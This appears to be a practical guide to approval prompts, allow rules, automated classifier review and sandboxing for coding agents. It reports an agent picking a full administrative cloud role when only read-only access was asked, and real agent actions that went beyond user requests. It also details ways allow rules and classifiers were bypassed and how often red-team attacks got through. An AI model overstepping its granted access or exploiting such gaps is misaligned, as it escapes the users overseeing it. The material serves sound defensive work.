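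Zhong and colleagues instead let the user review changes after the command has run but before they become permanent. Their file system, YoloFS, keeps the agent's file changes separate until the user accepts or discards them. The user can then see which files the agent added, altered or deleted, rather than having to predict this from a command. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other 3, the user could still reject the changes. A tired user could accept a bad list of changes as easily as a bad command. No one can take back a secret that the agent has already sent elsewhere, so YoloFS asks before the agent reads sensitive files.

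### Testing a team's own approvers

A team can test its own approvers by occasionally showing them a prompt for a command that they should obviously refuse and that won't run even if they approve it. The results give a better idea of the team's habits than published figures about other people using other software.

Anthropic's vendor changed the text of a real prompt. A team shouldn't build that ability into a working installation, because the software could then show one command and run another, which the approval record is meant to prevent. It is safer to put the test command in a separate record that the software cannot launch.

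1. Tell approvers that test prompts will appear over the coming weeks, but not when. This may make them more careful for a while, so the result will probably be a little too good. A secret test would avoid that, but could leave people suspicious of real prompts.
2. Write commands that clearly have nothing to do with the task, such as one that deletes an unrelated folder. Use the name of a folder that doesn't exist, so that nothing is lost even if the command somehow runs.
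3. Check on a test installation that approving the prompt runs nothing. "Allow always" must not create an allow rule either.
4. Show each person one test prompt at a random point in ordinary work. Record the answer, the time taken and how many prompts the person had already answered that session.
5. Afterwards, tell the person that it was a test and ask for the reason behind the answer.

Suppose 40 people each see one test prompt and 6 refuse it. The refusal rate is 15%, but with so few people the team's real rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives a range of plausible values:

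```
(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)
```

Here `p` is the observed rate (0.15), `n` is the number of prompts (40) and `z` is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 7% to 29%, which is precise enough for many decisions. The team may be catching fewer than a tenth of such commands or more than a quarter, but it is very unlikely to be catching most of them.

The formula is valid only if the answers are independent. If 10 people see four test prompts each, the answers from each person are correlated, because a careful person will tend to refuse all four. The real uncertainty is then larger than the formula gives.

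Showing that a change has helped takes more data. If the team redesigns its prompt and 12 of 40 people refuse in the next round, the rate has doubled from 15% to 30%, but the new interval is about 18% to 45%, so the difference could still be chance. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side of 15% takes roughly 200 test prompts. A team of five would need 40 prompts each, and by then they would be watching for the tests. A small team can use the test to find out whether its approvers miss nearly everything, but not to compare two similar designs.

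The team should also check how often people refuse ordinary commands. If people refuse 15% of the bad test commands and only 3% of ordinary ones, the test commands stood out to some extent, but if they refuse 12% of ordinary ones, the test commands hardly stood out. It also helps to know why people refused, since someone who refused only because the prompt appeared at a bad moment didn't recognise the danger.

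One test prompt is very weak evidence about any individual, so managers shouldn't use the answers to rate staff. People who expect to be marked down for a wrong approval may start refusing anything unfamiliar, which would raise the team's test score but delay its ordinary work.

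## Cutting the number of prompts safely

Approvers can give more attention to the prompts that matter when the agent shows fewer of them, but each prompt a team removes lets some command run without a person judging it. An allow rule, automated review or a sandbox then has to protect the user. The right choice depends on how much harm the command could do.

### Sorting commands into run, ask and refuse

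The following procedure sorts commands by whether someone can undo them (reversibility), what they can affect (reach), and what private data they can read or send (sensitivity).

1. Write down the command with its arguments, its directory and the machine that will run it. `rm -r build` can be harmless in one folder and a disaster in another.
2. For reversibility, name the thing that would restore the earlier state, such as a commit or a backup. If nobody can name one, treat the command as irreversible.
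3. For reach, list what the command can change outside the project, including the user's other files, other machines and services that other people use.
4. For sensitivity, check whether the command can read passwords, customer data or other private material, and whether it can send anything out.
5. Let the command run if it is easy to undo, stays inside the project and touches nothing private. Refuse it if it could do lasting harm to other people or expose secrets, and the agent's work never requires it. Ask about everything else.

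"Refuse" here means the agent can't run the command even if the approver agrees. Anyone who needs it has to run it by hand, so the list of refused commands should be short.

| Command | Can the user undo it? | Reach | Private material | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rg -n TODO` | It changes nothing | The project | Little, unless the project contains secrets | Run |
| `npm test` | Depends on the tests | Whatever the tests can reach | Depends on the tests | Run in a sandbox, otherwise ask |
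| `npm ci`, which installs the packages in the lockfile | Usually | The package registry and whatever install scripts can reach | Depends on the scripts | Run in a sandbox, otherwise ask |
| `rm -r build` | Yes, if the folder holds only generated files | One folder | None | Ask once, then allow it in that directory |
| `npm publish` | No, because others may already have a copy | Anyone who uses the package | The package may include private files | Ask every time |
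| `git push --force origin main` | Often not | Everyone who works on the branch | Possibly | Refuse |

Test runs and installations are hard to classify because they run code that doesn't appear in the command. `npm test` runs whatever the project's files specify, and the agent can usually edit those files. The user can be certain what such a command can reach only if it runs in a sandbox.

Teams can check their own sorting of commands against Claude Code's default lists for automated review. According to Anthropic, these lists allow file operations in the working directory and installing packages that the project already declares. They block force pushes, production deployments and mass deletion of cloud storage. They also block `git reset --hard`, which looks local and routine but can discard uncommitted work.

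A default can be wrong for a particular team, though. In March 2026 Anthropic listed pushing directly to the main branch among the actions it blocked, but the current list allows ordinary pushes to it. If a push to main automatically updates a public website, the change reaches every visitor, so the command belongs under "ask".

Some policies can't be turned into rules about commands. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), a study of the security instructions that people write for Claude Code, gives the example "never commit secrets", since no permission pattern inspects what a commit contains. The study used a classifier to estimate that built-in controls could cover 16.6% of the instructions, but a sample labelled by people suggests that the true share is lower.

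### What an allow rule really permits

An allow rule for `python3` permits far more than one for a search tool such as `rg`, because Python is an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives. That code can delete files, open connections or start other programs. The same is true of Node, Ruby and the shell. A user who clicks "always allow" on a small Python script may think they have approved only that script, when the saved rule covers the interpreter.

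According to Anthropic, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. It adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had interpreter rules that were nearly as broad. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules, so either about 48% or about 24% of users had a very broad rule.

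An argument pattern limits a rule to particular uses of a program. In OpenClaw, a rule for `python3` with the `argPattern` value `^safe\.py$` matches `python3 safe.py` but not `python3 other.py`. The `^` and `$` tie the pattern to the start and end of the arguments. Without them, the rule would also match longer arguments that contain the permitted name.

An older rule that permits `python3` with any arguments would undo this narrowing, because OpenClaw falls back to that rule when the pattern doesn't match. The user has to delete the older rule. The pattern also checks only the script's name. OpenClaw's documented rule fields don't include a file digest, so the rule will probably still match after someone rewrites `safe.py`. Scripts covered by a standing rule should therefore be in a folder that the agent can't change.

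When commands are joined with `&&`, OpenClaw requires each one to match a rule, so permission to run `echo` does not extend to the commands after it. When `strictInlineEval` is on, choosing "allow always" does not create a lasting rule for code passed directly to an interpreter on the command line.

### Two repairs to OpenClaw's allow rules

Even a narrow rule fails if the software matches it to the wrong program. The developers of OpenClaw had assumed that a program's name was enough to identify it, so in early versions a rule that named only `echo` could match any program called `echo` on a Mac node, including one in the project folder. OSV's *GHSA-7f4q-9rqh-x36p* (2026) describes the flaw, which affected users who had turned on allow rules and written them as bare names.

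OpenClaw 2026.2.22 matched only full paths and rejected new rules without one. It converted old rules to the path of the program last used, if it had recorded that path. OpenClaw has since brought back bare names in a safer form, matching them only when the command is also a bare name that the system looks up in its usual program folders. A rule for `rg` therefore covers the installed search program but not `./rg`. A full path is still safer if the agent can write to one of those folders.

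The same version fixed how OpenClaw saved "allow always" rules. If a user permanently allowed `timeout 5 date`, which prints the date but stops the program if it takes more than five seconds, OpenClaw could save a rule for the wrapper, `timeout`, and later run a different program inside it without a prompt. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's allow-always wrapper persistence could bypass future approvals and enable command execution* (2026) attributes this to saving the wrapper instead of the program the user meant to trust.

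OpenClaw now saves the path of the inner program for five common wrappers, including `timeout` and `env`, and saves no rule if it can't safely identify that program. The advisory doesn't mention removing existing rules, so anyone who used "allow always" before the repair should check their saved rules and delete any that allow a wrapper.

A reviewer can easily test both repairs with harmless commands. One test is to permanently allow `timeout 5 date` and then request `timeout 5 whoami`, which prints the account name. Another is to allow `date`, put a harmless program of the same name in the project folder and request `./date`. Both requests should trigger a prompt.

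### How Claude Code's automated review works

An allow rule can't depend on what the user asked for. In one case at Anthropic, an employee wanted read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. A rule that permitted the command for assigning roles would have allowed this. Anthropic reports that auto mode, Claude Code's automated review, blocked it because the role didn't match the request.

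In auto mode, Claude Code takes these steps in order and stops at the first one that settles the matter:

1. It applies the user's rules. A deny rule blocks the command, an ask rule triggers a prompt and an allow rule lets the command run.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the working directory. Protected settings files are an exception, and the first read outside the working directory triggers a prompt.
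3. It sends most other actions, including most shell commands, to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to block them.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can look for another way to do the task.

Allow rules take effect before the classifier runs, so a broad rule could let the riskiest commands bypass it. In auto mode, Claude Code therefore suspends rules that permit any shell command, any use of an interpreter or any script run through a package manager. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such rules can't be complete. The suspended rules return when the user leaves auto mode, so if someone with a broad Python rule switches to manual approval, Python commands run with neither the classifier's check nor a prompt. Deleting the rule is safer than relying on its suspension.

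Narrow rules such as `Bash(npm test)` stay active. According to Anthropic, even these can allow a destructive argument that the rule's author didn't anticipate. Setting `autoMode.classifyAllShell` to `true` suspends all allow rules for shell commands but adds a short wait to each command.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and most of the agent's actions. Claude Code withholds the results of those actions, so text planted in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. It also withholds the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to approve a bad command. A separate check scans the results for prompt injection before the agent reads them.

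### Hard denials and the return to manual approval

The user can overrule a classifier block in the `soft_deny` category by directly requesting the exact action. "Force-push this branch" is specific enough, but "clean up the repo" is not. Entries under `hard_deny` block an action whatever the user says. By default, this category covers sending code or secrets to outside destinations. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

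Teams can add their own entries to either list, but a new list replaces the built-in one unless it includes `"$defaults"`. Someone who adds one hard denial without it removes the built-in protection against data leaving the machine. Individual developers can also add exceptions that override an organisation's soft denials. Anthropic recommends using deny rules in the administrator-controlled settings for limits that nobody should be able to relax, because these rules take effect before the classifier.

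The classifier also applies limits stated in the conversation, such as "don't push". But it rereads them from the conversation each time, so a limit can disappear when the software compresses a long session, as Yue's instruction to OpenClaw did. A deny rule still applies after compression because it doesn't depend on the conversation.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code pauses automated review and goes back to asking the user. Users can't change these limits. This prompt deserves more care than most because it appears only after repeated blocks, and a reflexive approval both runs the waiting action and turns automated review back on.

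Claude Code originally ended the run at this point if there was no user to ask. According to the current documentation, it now refuses the action and the agent keeps working. It also refuses an action if the classifier returns no usable answer.

### Where auto mode is the default

Auto mode was at first the default only on individual and team plans. By November 2026 it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which was checked against version 2.1.322. Manual mode is still the default for unattended runs, programs built with Anthropic's Agent SDK and organisations using the configuration for US health-privacy rules.

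Users and administrators can override the default in settings, and a session starts in manual mode if its model doesn't support auto mode. Users can check the active mode in the status bar before starting work.

### How often the classifier is wrong

| Test of auto mode | Error measured | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff | Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Actions allowed | 17% |
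| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Attempts allowed | 5.7% |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, before and after changes | Attacks allowed | 12%, then 7% |

The first three rows come from Anthropic's March account. The 17% rate matters most for ordinary use because it comes from actions the agent really attempted while trying to help. There were only 52 such actions, so the Wilson interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%. The classifier has since moved to a newer default model, so the current rate may differ.

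Anthropic accepted missing more bad actions in return for fewer interruptions. Its classifier starts with a quick check that blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 bad ones. A slower check then reviews whatever the quick one flagged. Adding this second check cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of bad actions missed to 17%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. It might treat "clean up the PR" (a pull request) as permission for a force push, or one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. Users can reduce this risk by naming what the agent must not touch and putting lasting limits in deny rules.

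Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks looking for attacks the classifier would miss. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the revised classifier caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Anthropic warns that the final miss rate of 7% is not an estimate for ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to make the classifier fail.

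Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks off, so the test shows very little about how much protection auto mode added. Repeated attempts at the same scenario also aren't independent, and even with no successes in 72 scenarios, about 4% of similar scenarios could still work.

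Willison doubts that any classifier could stop an agent from running a harmful software package when the project's own setup instructions include it, because the command would look like a normal part of the job. A lower error rate on the existing tests wouldn't answer his objection, which is that the classifier lacks the information to recognize the harm. He therefore prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that a misdirected agent could use to do harm.

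### Automated review in OpenClaw and Codex

| | Claude Code | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model reviews | Most shell commands that no rule settles | Commands that match no allow rule | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| After the review | The agent tries another way, and repeated blocks bring back prompts | A person decides if the review doesn't settle it | The agent tries another way, and repeated denials end the run |
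| Default | On for interactive sessions | Off, and commands run without prompts | Off, and the user answers prompts |

Claude Code suspends broad rules, but OpenClaw's documentation doesn't mention a similar safeguard. In OpenClaw's `auto` mode, a rule that allows `python3` would therefore apparently let any script bypass the reviewer. Users should remove such rules before they turn on `auto`.

Codex runs most commands inside a sandbox without asking for approval. Its reviewer, another Codex agent with a narrower task, sees only actions that need to cross the sandbox's limits. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer denies actions such as sending secrets to untrusted places, searching for credentials and causing serious damage that can't be undone. If the user overrides a denial, the reviewer takes this into account but can still refuse when the policy forbids exceptions.

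OpenAI reports that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval, and that the reviewer approves about 99% of the actions it reviews. Like the 97% approval rate among Claude Code's users, these figures don't show how many of the approved actions were bad.

Trajectory Labs' test gives some evidence that Codex's Auto-review mode reduces successful prompt injections. Injected instructions succeeded in 19.03% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access, and in 5.83% with Auto-review. That is a reduction of about two-thirds, a much clearer effect than the test could show for Claude Code. However, Anthropic paid for this comparison with a competitor, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time the results appeared. The test also replaced both companies' browser tools, which may have their own protections.

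### Sandboxes as the limit on a wrong approval

People and classifiers will both approve some bad commands. The operating system enforces a sandbox after the command starts, so the sandbox limits the damage whether a person or a classifier made the mistake. Anthropic points out that any probabilistic defence will miss some cases, and says it has put most of its engineering effort into containment.

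If `npm test` runs in a sandbox that allows changes only inside the project and blocks all network connections, a hostile test can't install a program outside the project or send anyone a password file. The network limit matters as much as the file limit, because a command that can connect anywhere can send out whatever it can read. The test can still damage the project, and Anthropic notes that sandboxed commands can delete the working directory, so the project also needs a recent copy somewhere else.

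A sandbox also removes the need for many prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, published in October 2025, reported that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Other teams' projects and sandbox settings may differ from Anthropic's, and a team that often works with outside services will probably see a smaller reduction.

Cutting prompts with a sandbox takes work. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but says it takes a lot of work to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. If the sandbox blocks a test suite from reaching a local database, or an installer from reaching a package registry, the user has to add an exception or run the command outside the sandbox. A sandbox with too many exceptions gives little protection, but users may be tempted to turn it off if it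 blocks too much of their work.

The easiest way to start is with one project, whose routine commands the team can run in the sandbox for a week, allowing access only to the folders and hosts they turn out to need. Allowing access to `~/project` is reasonable, but allowing access to the whole home directory usually isn't, because it contains keys and browser data.

How a product handles sandbox failures also needs checking. By default, Claude Code can retry a failed sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and an allow rule can approve the retry without a prompt. Strict sandbox mode turns these retries off. OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex in a sandbox and says its setup requires approval for connections to unfamiliar domains.

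### Permissions that cover less than a whole tool

When an agent asks to search a sales folder, "allow once" means another prompt for the next search, while "always allow" may permit searches everywhere. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a system that offers intermediate choices for tools that agents reach through MCP.

ConLeash describes each request by what it reads, where the result goes, how sensitive the data is and what the action changes. If the user allows reading in the sales folder, later searches there run without a prompt. A search of the whole home directory goes beyond that permission, so ConLeash prompts again. Users can also use ordinary language to set limits that later approvals can't override, such as "never send files outside this project".

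In a study with 16 participants, people chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts. ConLeash's permissions were narrower, and 41.9% of requests ran because an earlier permission covered them. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference. The study was too small and short to show whether people would choose suitable boundaries over months of work, but it suggests that people will accept narrower permissions if the prompt offers them.

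Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions containing 1,435 tool requests. They used ConLeash's own definition to identify 291 requests that went beyond what the user had earlier allowed. ConLeash detected 278 of these and Claude Code's auto mode detected 6. The 285 that auto mode didn't detect weren't necessarily dangerous, since a request to read a second project folder, for example, may be exactly what the user wants. ConLeash would also have interrupted the work for about one request in five.

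A language model still has to describe each request before ConLeash can apply its fixed rules. The description took 4.69 seconds on average, and the decision took about 8 milliseconds. If the description is wrong, ConLeash applies its rules to the wrong action. In the study, ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 limits that participants wrote, and the three failures involved vague limits such as "don't touch my photos".

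Other designs have similar trade-offs. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems for three qualities: little effort for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. None fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Users often had to choose between frequent prompts and review by a model, with little control over that review. In Claude Cowork, the researchers found no way in the app to withdraw access to a folder, and old sessions kept their permissions when reopened. However, the commercial products generally offered more ways to update permissions than the research proposals did.

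Standing permissions therefore tend to accumulate. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), who also worked on ConLeash, found the same when they reviewed 21 products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. In those products, "always allow" widened an agent's access and nothing systematically narrowed it again. A team can narrow access by hand. OpenClaw records when each allow rule last matched a command, so someone can delete the unused rules every month. If a deleted rule turns out to be necessary, the user has to answer one more prompt.

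### Unattended agents, laptops and production systems

For an unattended agent, every command in the "ask" group has to become "run" or "refuse" before the work starts. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode suits this because it refuses anything that would normally trigger a prompt. The agent can still do routine reading and anything its allow rules permit. It should run in a container or virtual machine that holds only the files and credentials for its task, and someone should read the list of refused commands afterwards. If the same harmless command keeps appearing there, it needs a narrow allow rule.

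On a developer's laptop, tests, builds and other routine commands should run in a sandbox, with automated review for commands that have to run outside it. This removes most prompts without giving the agent unrestricted access to the machine. The developer should add ask rules, which require approval, for publishing and for pushes that update a live service. Claude Code compares these rules with the command as written, so a rule may miss the same command written differently. Where the check has to be thorough, Anthropic suggests a hook, a small program that inspects the command's full text.

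A production system needs stricter limits because one mistake can affect all its users. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. But Claude Code applies ask rules before the classifier, so judging by the documented order, the approver's answer replaces automated review. Human approval alone is a weak safeguard for a live database, since most people in Anthropic's own test approved a clearly dangerous command.

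It is safer to give the agent read-only access and have it write its proposed change to a file. A separate deployment system, whose credentials the agent never holds, can then test the change and require a named person's approval before applying it.
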